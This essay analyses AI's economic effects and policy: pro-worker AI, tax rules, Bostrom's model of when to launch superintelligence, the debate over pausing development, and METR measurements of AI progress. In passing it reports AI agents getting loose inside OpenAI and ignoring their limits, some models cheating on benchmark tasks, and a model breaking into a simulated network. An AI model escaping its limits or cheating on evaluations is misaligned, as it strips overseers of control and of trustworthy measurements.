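| After the robots | 4 | 100 | 25 | 2 |

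Output per worker has risen two and a half times, but an extra worker is worth only a fifth as much to the owner as before. So the owner has less reason to hire, and the remaining four workers would find it hard to argue for a raise.

Whether anyone else gains depends on how much the robots save. If each worker costs $20 an hour, packing used to cost $200 an hour, and the four who stay cost $80. Robots that cost another $20 an hour would halve the total. The warehouse could then cut its prices, and its customers could spend the savings on other things, which would create work for some of the six people who left. If the robots cost $110 an hour, they would save only $10, or 5%, but the owner might still buy them, and six people would lose their jobs.

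Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for technology that replaces workers but hardly lowers prices. Their usual example is the self-checkout machine, which mainly shifts the work of scanning from cashiers to customers. Groceries hardly get cheaper, so there is little new demand to make up for the lost jobs.

New tasks have the opposite effect, because they create work for people. Hardly anyone was called a data scientist before 2008, but by 2024 there were 246,000 in the US. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. They think new tasks are the main reason automation has not driven labour's share of income towards zero. In the US that share rose for most of the twentieth century, even as machines took over more work.

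People who lose old tasks may not get the new ones. After 1980, machines mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. Recovery can also be slow. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages in general rose only later, as railways, new industries and offices created different kinds of work.

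Tyler Cowen told Acemoglu in the interview that he saw no reason to be negative about automation, because it had brought prosperity since the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu replied that he was not against automation, which spares people a lot of back-breaking work, but that wages grew so fast after the Second World War because new tasks came along with automation. His evidence is clearest for particular trades and places. For example, the wages of people who did welding and painting fell where companies adopted robots heavily. He admitted that the effect on a whole economy is harder to isolate.

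### What pro-worker AI would look like

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by letting people do more. To show how demanding this definition is, they imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, only the last of which is unambiguously good for workers. The first gives such detailed instructions that anyone with a screwdriver can do the repairs, so airlines would stop paying for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

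Some existing AI tools appear to help workers. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, built an assistant that suggests how to repair faulty equipment and drafts maintenance reports. Engineers who use it reportedly finish those reports in half the time. In China, a delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and back, so couriers with hearing impairments could talk to customers. These couriers had received worse customer reviews than others, and the tool closed the gap. The evidence of a benefit to workers is better for the couriers, because reviews measure how well they did their jobs. The benefit to Schneider's engineers is less clear, because faster reports might lead the company to take on more repairs or to employ fewer engineers.

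The same software can help workers or control them. A cleaning assistant called Empowerment Companion tells workers which product will remove a stain and checks the result with a camera. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson guess that there is little technical difference between the two, and they say they do not know whether employers will eventually use the cleaning assistant the way Amazon uses Flex. Steering research towards helpful tools would therefore not be enough without some influence over how employers use them.

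### Why companies might not build it

Companies may neglect tools that make workers more productive, even though such tools should also be profitable. One reason is that the company that invents a new kind of work gets only part of the benefit. Acemoglu notes in *The AI road not taken* that much of it goes to workers, whose wages rise, and to other firms that later find better ways to use the invention. Managers may also prefer machines because machines make workers easier to replace. If specialists earn high wages because a product depends on them, automating their work can transfer money to shareholders even if total output falls.

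OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu called the industry's ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it draws attention away from tools designed for particular jobs. An electrician, for example, needs reliable advice based on records of real repairs. In the same article, Acemoglu questions whether this requires a general model that can also hold a conversation and write sonnets.

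He and his co-authors also think full automation will often fail, because a system working alone has to be right almost every time, while one that advises people can be useful despite occasional mistakes. That argument has weakened as AI has improved, but it still applies to jobs in which a single mistake can do serious damage, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy in Narayanan's tests.

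### A forecast of small gains

Acemoglu's worry about so-so automation rests partly on his 2024 forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) by only about half a percent over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) gives the main inputs. AI might affect about 20% of tasks, about 23% of those might be worth automating within ten years, and the average saving would be about 27%. The first two figures give about 5% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046), and saving 27% on those would be worth a little over 1%. Acemoglu's estimate is lower mainly because wages are only part of companies' costs.

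In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to raise productivity by only about 0.55% over ten years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). The data so far are consistent with his estimate. In July he wrote that AI had not yet shown up in productivity statistics, and the economist Gregory Daco also says that the recent American gains predate AI. But this is weak evidence for the estimate, because a gain of about 0.05% a year would be too small to detect in national figures. A much larger effect could also still come if companies are slow to reorganise.

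Acemoglu's inputs look less secure than his result. They date from 2023 and 2024, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to AI agents that write software. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other inputs and reached a very different forecast. Acemoglu says that huge gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near.

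Gans expects larger gains. Reorganising a business around AI is difficult, so he thinks companies will do it only where the benefit is big enough to justify the trouble. If so, there will be less so-so automation than Acemoglu fears. Workers could still lose out. Cheaper goods leave customers with more to spend, but this creates jobs only if there are tasks that people still do better or more cheaply than machines.

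Acemoglu thinks slower adoption may also be wise, and he and Todd Lensman have modeled when it would be. He says the faster companies move, the harder it is for them to change direction. Slower adoption would limit the use of AI rather than its development, though he blames much of the hurry on investors who expect AGI soon.

### What governments could change

The US tax system gives companies a reason to prefer machines. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes taxing automation more heavily, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the effective tax in recent decades has been about 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment, software and buildings. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 before tax, and software can do it for $110. With these taxes, the worker costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the company buys the software even though it costs more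 before tax. If the tax on both were 15%, the worker would cost $115 and the software $126.50.

Equal rates would mostly discourage so-so automation, since employers would choose software that does the job for $30 under either system. Developers would have less reason to build tools that employers buy only because of the tax difference. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that replacing the US tax system of the 2010s with the best possible rates would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. These figures come from a model rather than an actual reform. The Tax Foundation objects that the argument ignores the useful work cashiers can do once machines take over the checkouts. Raising taxes on all software would also make pro-worker tools more expensive, so cutting taxes on employment would be a better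 way to equalise the rates.

Research grants could pay for tools that companies neglect. The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. That is little compared with what private companies spend, but it could be enough to study questions such as how to design AI that improves people's decisions. Researchers have found that some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest competitive prizes, so that officials would not have to choose the best design in advance. They doubt, though, that it would be politically acceptable in the US for many publicly funded companies to fail.

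Governments have more influence as customers. They pay for over 40% of American health care and 92% of school spending, so they could offer to buy tools that help nurses make better decisions or show teachers which pupils are stuck. In 2009, a law introduced payments and penalties to encourage hospitals to adopt electronic health records. About 10% of hospitals had them at the time, and nearly all did within a decade. This is good evidence that governments can speed up adoption, but it does not show that they can tell which tools will make staff more valuable.

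Giving workers a say in how AI is used would draw on their knowledge of what their jobs involve. Unions could negotiate over it with employers, and safety rules could restrict untested systems that monitor staff or decide whom to dismiss. Workers accept some new technology. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI that could imitate their writing, which was one of the issues in their 2023 strike. In Germany, where unions have seats on company boards, they tend to support automation because they expect to share in the gains. However, unions mainly protect people who already have jobs, so they might oppose a tool that would let newcomers do the same work.

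### Can anyone tell which inventions will help?

Critics object that steering needs knowledge nobody has. Noah Smith argues in *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea* that someone in 1870 who knew cars, electricity and telephones were coming could have named some jobs that each would destroy, but could not have known how many it would create or what those would pay. Experts on AI have done no better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but six years later there was a worldwide shortage of them. Smith thinks a panel that tried to favour the right inventions would reward and punish developers almost at random.

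An invention that replaces workers may also lead to one that helps them. In *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, gives the example of mechanical telephone switches. AT&T introduced them in the 1930s, and they replaced many female operators. Years later, many of these women were out of work or in lower-paid jobs. Younger women found other work, and the mechanical switches led to the digital ones that modern communications depend on. The group also worries that large AI companies would use their greater expertise to shape the rules in their own favour.

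Gans thinks the idea of pro-worker AI is confused. He points out that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson hesitate to call a tool pro-worker if it lets less skilled people do what experts do, because the experts may then earn less. But schools do the same thing. Reading was a valuable skill when few people could do it, and universal education made it ordinary, yet hardly anyone would call that bad for workers. Gans would rather start by identifying what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution, and he finds it hard to connect most of Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's proposals to such a failure.

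John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a similar complaint about the July statement. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes him as saying he is glad nobody decided to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu answered that the present focus on AGI is already an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. In his view, AI has a direction whether or not governments try to influence it, and leaving that direction to a few companies does not make it neutral.

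Smith's objection is a strong one against a commission that approves some inventions and bans others, but most of the proposals do not require one. Equal taxes require no prediction about any particular tool. A school could try a tool in a few classrooms and drop it if it did not help, which requires some judgement but no fifty-year forecast. If AI spreads slowly, governments can learn from many such trials, but they could not wait too long because AI systems become harder to redesign once many people depend on them.

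The telephone switches are harder to answer, because equal taxes might have delayed them. But a tax would not have banned the switches, and researchers could still have worked on better ones. The switches also show how badly a useful invention can hurt the people it replaces. Gans demands a market failure, and a good candidate is the benefits that inventors of new tasks create but cannot collect. Those benefits justify research grants much better than they justify, say, looser licensing rules for nurses.

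Smith would rather give workers more bargaining power and a stronger welfare state, including cash payments that would be easy to increase if jobs disappeared. Taxes on profits could rise automatically when labour's share of income fell too low. These policies would work whichever inventions replaced people. His support for unions overlaps with the call to give workers a voice. Acemoglu also wants a better safety net, but he thinks shared prosperity has depended mainly on good jobs and less on redistribution. He doubts that payments alone could last, because people without work might lack the political power to keep them.

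These instruments work best while people still have something to add. Equal taxes can save a job that a person does for $100 and a machine for $110, but not one that a machine does for $5. If AI came to outperform people at nearly every task, including new ones, a government that wanted to keep human work valuable would have to reserve some jobs for people by law or restrain general AI development. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cannot rule out such a future, but they think it is distant and that it would be foolish to plan only for it.

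## What delay would cost

Restraining general AI development, whether to protect human work or to prevent a catastrophe, would delay the good that AI could do. Critics also fear that a pause would end in a sudden jump in capability, or never end. The size of each drawback depends on how fast AI's capabilities would otherwise grow and how fast people would put them to use.

### Lives lost while waiting

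About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He asks when launching one would maximise the life expectancy of everyone now alive. He compares the decision to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease, and the patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

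In the simplest version of Bostrom's argument, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Even a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would then leave an average of 42 years (0.03 × 1,400), slightly more than 40. Bostrom claims only that such a gamble is better for life expectancy, not that it is acceptable. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below a third (1 − 40/60).

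A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. The best delay in years is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (0.025 and about 0.0007). If the answer is zero or less, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

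| Fall in risk each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The model recommends the longest delays when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and need not last long if it is very fast. Roughly, another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, since about 2.5% of people die during that year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year removes five points. Once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%, another year would remove only about two points, so the model recommends launching. Carlsmith's threshold is much lower. He thinks a year's delay is worthwhile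 if it lowers the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be about 200 million deaths. The real figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a wait of several years. With the real death rate, a risk that started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year would justify waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months.

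Bostrom then relaxes some of his assumptions. If people care less about years in the distant future, they should usually wait longer, and if life after the launch would be much better than life now, they should wait less. The best date also differs from person to person, because someone who is old or seriously ill has much less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old.

He does support short pauses once developers have a system ready to launch. He expects safety work to go fastest just after that point, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. This fastest period might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly quick progress. For many of the risks he considers, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

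Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that today's leads are a few months, which might cover the initial burst but not the productive year after it. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, doubts that waiting for the right moment is wise. By then a company would have a system that could earn enormous sums as soon as it was switched on, so stopping could be harder than it is now.

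### Counting people who do not exist yet

However, Bostrom concluded in his best-known work on delay, the 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He counted everyone who might ever live, including people who might one day settle other galaxies. Any delay in reaching that future would lose a vast number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them. Such a civilisation could last for billions of years, and 1% of one billion years is ten million.

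The two papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. Bostrom explains in a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse the risk to future generations, but left it out because the paper was already so long. He adds that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors too.

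Matthew Barnett, who wrote against a long pause in a 2023 online debate, objected to the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" because it treats people alive today as replaceable. By that reasoning, nothing would be lost if everyone died painlessly and equally happy strangers took their place. The reasoning also assumes that people would build an equally good civilisation after a million years of delay. Barnett found that assumption odd in an argument used by people who worry that human values are fragile, since a million years of cultural change could alter those values too.

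Few people hold either view in its pure form. Someone who cares about both their parents and future generations would accept a longer delay than is optimal in the 2026 model, but one far shorter than ten million years.

### How gradual progress changes the cost in lives

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that AI may arrive through many small advances. If it does, some of the medical benefits could come early and make further delay less harmful. If people became confident that within five years medicine would slow age-related decline by 90%, they might prefer to put off superintelligence for 50 years, because most of them would live to see it. He calculates that their risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than their current risk over ten years. He thinks a quick improvement on this scale is unlikely, since new treatments have to pass clinical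 trials and then reach patients around the world.

Slow diffusion can also reduce the harm from a pause, but only if new inventions would have to wait in a backlog. If each new drug takes ten years to get from a computer to a pharmacy, inventing it a year later means patients get it a year later. But if hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, a year's delay in inventing more may cause no deaths. Spending the money on clinical trials could then save more people than a faster AI model would.

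If progress is so slow that superintelligence is 50 years away, many people alive today will die before it arrives whatever anyone decides, so another year's delay would do them less harm. But a long wait does more harm if weaker AI makes the world more dangerous in the meantime, for example by spreading the ability to make weapons.

### A jump when the pause ends

In the same 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause could turn gradual progress into a jump. Chips could keep improving while governments stopped companies from training larger models. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a company could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty. If the limit were then lifted suddenly, the next model could be far more capable than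 the last.

Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from jumps like this. After a jump, developers might have no chance to correct faults while they were small, and the older systems they trusted might be too weak to help check the new one. A pause could therefore make AI less safe by removing the small steps that allowed these corrections and checks.

The size of this overhang depends largely on how long the pause lasts. At the same rate of improvement, a dollar would buy about 15% more computing power after six months and 74% more after two years. Better training methods could matter more. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition had halved about every nine months. At that rate, training would become about six times as efficient in two years. Much of the research on training methods needs only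 small experiments, so it would continue under a limit on large training runs.

How the pause ends also matters. If regulators doubled the permitted amount of computing every six months, companies would need only two years to use a sixteenfold increase that had built up over ten. Belrose doubted that governments would stick to a careful schedule. Pressure to lift the limit all at once would grow as other countries caught up.

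Overhang is therefore a bigger problem when a pause is long and when chips and methods are improving quickly. Little unused potential builds up if progress is slow because chips have almost stopped improving, but it can build up as fast as ever if progress is slow only because firms are slow to adopt AI.

### Which of Belrose's premises have aged

When GPT-4 was the strongest model, Belrose complained that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing better to study. Before 2020, when they had no general AI systems to test, much of their theoretical work produced nothing useful. A pause in late 2026 would leave them with far more capable models, some of which have already shown the kinds of faults that researchers want to understand. They might still learn less from these models than from the next generation, but they would have plenty to study.

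Belrose also thought that alignment was going well and found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned. That confidence looks less justified now. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, reports that AI agents were already getting loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Belrose had expected training to find and remove harmful plans quite reliably. These incidents show that training had failed to make the models respect their limits, though they do not prove that the models were secretly planning to take over.

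Another premise was that a pause would not restrict hardware, which was true of most proposals in 2023. Some later proposals do restrict it, including Buterin's plan to switch off most industrial AI chips and the call to stop building large data centres. If fewer data centres were built, fewer chips would be sitting unused when a pause ended, though chip designers could keep improving their products.

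Other parts of the argument have held up better. A pause in only a few countries could still push work into less careful ones, and a badly designed limit could still leave loopholes. Critics answered in 2023 that pause advocates wanted time to set up lasting rules, under which companies could resume work that met a safety standard, and that hardly anyone wanted to stop everything temporarily and then remove all limits at once. That answers the objection to a sudden restart but leads to Barnett's worry that the standard might be impossible to meet.

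Part of the disagreement was about the danger. Belrose put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2%. At that risk, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is zero unless safety work goes extraordinarily fast. At Irving's 50%, the best delay is years long for most rates of safety progress. People whose estimates differ this much would disagree about a pause even if they agreed about overhang.

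### A pause that becomes permanent

Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might ban it outright. They might keep extending a short pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they might allow AI in principle but regulate it so heavily that nobody could build it. He compared this to nuclear power in the US, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

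Biologists soon lifted their 1974 halt to some genetic experiments, and the 2014 US pause on certain virus research was also temporary. Barnett feared that an AI pause would be different because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. He doubted that a company could show within decades that its model was not hiding its intentions, if that were required. Because of overhang, a pause would also become more frightening to lift the longer it lasted.

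Bostrom suggests that a delay could also drag on even if everyone wants it to end, just as a swimmer who intends to jump into cold water may keep deciding to wait one more minute. If the people in charge of a launch were always fairly young and healthy, each generation might prefer to leave it to the next. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the decision.

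Barnett feared that a pause could become permanent, but he also argued that training powerful AI would eventually become so cheap that only an extremely intrusive global authority could stop it. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary improvements could bring the price back down within a decade. Without such an authority, a pause would probably fail long before it became permanent. The danger of a permanent halt therefore comes mainly from a very strong international system, and much less from a six-month pause in one country. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm.

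wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in November, argues that no such authority would be needed, because investors could end progress by leaving. On this view, AI has advanced so quickly because companies have spent more and more on it, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, in which only the general improvement of chips would push AI forward. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

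A loss of investment could make a pause last longer than anyone intended. But better chips would keep lowering the price of trying again. If computing costs halved every two and a half years, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of an AI winter would cost about $63 million ten years later. Many more companies could afford that, and one of them would probably try. Neural networks recovered after researchers had neglected them for decades. A winter might deprive people of many years of benefits without being permanent.

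An AI winter would also reduce the overhang. If investors left, companies would have little money to stockpile chips or to train a huge model when the limit ended. If investors kept funding data centres, the jump in capabilities could be large, but restarting would be easy. A pause could lead to both a jump and a difficult restart, since research on methods would continue either way, but the two problems are unlikely to be at their worst together.

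A pause in development is less likely to cause an AI winter if businesses are adopting AI slowly. Most have yet to reorganise around the AI that already exists, so AI companies could keep earning money from it while they stopped training stronger models. Slow growth in capability makes a winter more likely if investors are already disappointed, because a pause could be their final reason to leave. The halts of summer 2026 didn't test this, because they lasted only a few weeks and investors could easily tolerate that.

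### What is the pause for?

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Senator Bernie Sanders what a pause would be for. Sanders had given one reason the month before, in a letter telling the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). That suggests the pause should end once people can control the machines. But The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026) reports that he left open how long the pause would last and what would allow work to restart.

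Sanders's plans became harder to interpret in September, when he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence as well as the pause (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). If superintelligence is banned forever, the pause cannot be a time to prepare for it, so its purpose must be to make less capable systems safe or something else. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that Sanders mixes up separate problems and proposes the wrong solution to them.

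The purpose of a pause determines what to stop and when to start again. If a pause is meant to give safety researchers time, it should cover the most capable models and last as long as they are learning enough to justify it. If it is meant to protect workers until legislators improve unemployment pay, it could end when the law takes effect, and slower adoption might help more than a halt to training. A pause without a stated purpose has no clear point at which to end, which makes Barnett's worry more serious.

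Some of these reasons for a pause are weaker if capability grows slowly. Legislators would have more time to write a law even if development continued, and stopping for a year would prevent only a small advance. Safety researchers may still need the extra time if their own work is also slow.

Even a pause with a clear purpose needs a criterion for when to end. In one of Bostrom's models, developers repeatedly test a finished system, and the chance that it fails each test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Suppose they run three independent tests without changing the system. A system with a 10% risk would pass all three about 73% of the time, one with a 20% risk about 51%, and one with an 80% risk less than 1%. These tests would expose a very dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

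Even with better tests, people would have to decide how much risk to accept. Someone who counts only people alive now might restart development at a 10% risk of extinction, because many of those people would die while waiting for the risk to fall to 5%. But someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live would keep waiting, and could reasonably do so for centuries if the risk kept falling.

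## How gradual AI progress has been

The harm a delay would do, and the size of any jump after it, depend on how fast AI is improving and how quickly people are adopting it. In 2026, frontier models have improved very fast and AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but most businesses have changed much less.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, times them, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time professionals need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run unattended.

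In November 2025 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, or less than fourfold a year.

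Progress has surprised even specialists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be more than 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range.

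METR's exact time horizons are uncertain because, before the November update, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and because some models cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. It also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

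### Can a smooth trend hide a jump?

A steady doubling time may not mean that progress is gradual in the strict sense, because the steps may not be equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no unit of AI capability always represents the same amount of improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Without such a unit, nobody can settle from a chart whether a new model was a big leap or a small increment.

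Average performance can also improve smoothly when performance on individual tasks does not. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third. If tasks move from the second group to the first a few at a time, the average rises steadily, but a particular task may go from impossible to routine with a single new model.

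Success rates can rise especially fast on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right 80% of the time, it completes the whole proof about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to about 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

Something like this may have happened in mathematics. In mid-2025 the best models matched the world's top high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 2026 results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in November with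 internal Claude models.

Some of the suddenness came from how companies published their results. OpenAI released work on 372 open problems on a single day in October, though it could have released them one by one. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its model had fully solved 63% of them and special cases of another 27%, using about three hours of ordinary computing for each. But the timing of announcements cannot explain why so many famous problems that had been open for decades were solved within six months. Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and November 2026, METR's time horizon doubled about four times without an obvious break in the trend.

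Gradual progress may give less warning than people hope, because average capability can improve smoothly while a dangerous ability appears between one model and the next. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to enter. METR's trend helps people predict roughly how capable the next model will be, but not which new things it will be able to do.

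### How much of AI research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how much of their research AI can do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help about 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution.

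These numbers are rising quickly, but they also show how much real work differs from METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length METR's trend implies for the same models. The trend's figure was about 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas real research tasks depend on context and may have no clear answer. Some of the tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Researchers may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability.

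AI models are particularly weak at choosing what to work on. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the evidence is mixed. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time.

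### Why faster research may not bring equally fast progress

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five spent writing code and five spent waiting for models to train. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project still takes six weeks, so it goes only about 1.7 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

Progress may also get harder. If each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the last, researchers must double their speed each time just to maintain the pace. In its August 2026 analysis, IFP accepted that AI companies were rapidly automating their research, but thought even full automation might only continue the existing trend in capability. It added that a shortage of data could limit growth, and that gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

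When IFP wrote, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. The best evidence since then comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times.

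Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It is also unclear how much of the change was a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a short online post, redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. METR's assessment rejects the idea that there was only a jump. If dprkay is right, Anthropic's progress was neither smooth nor twice as fast for the whole period.

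### Many users and small economic effects

People have taken up AI quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February, and found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Revenue has grown faster still. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that sales by frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and were growing at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026.

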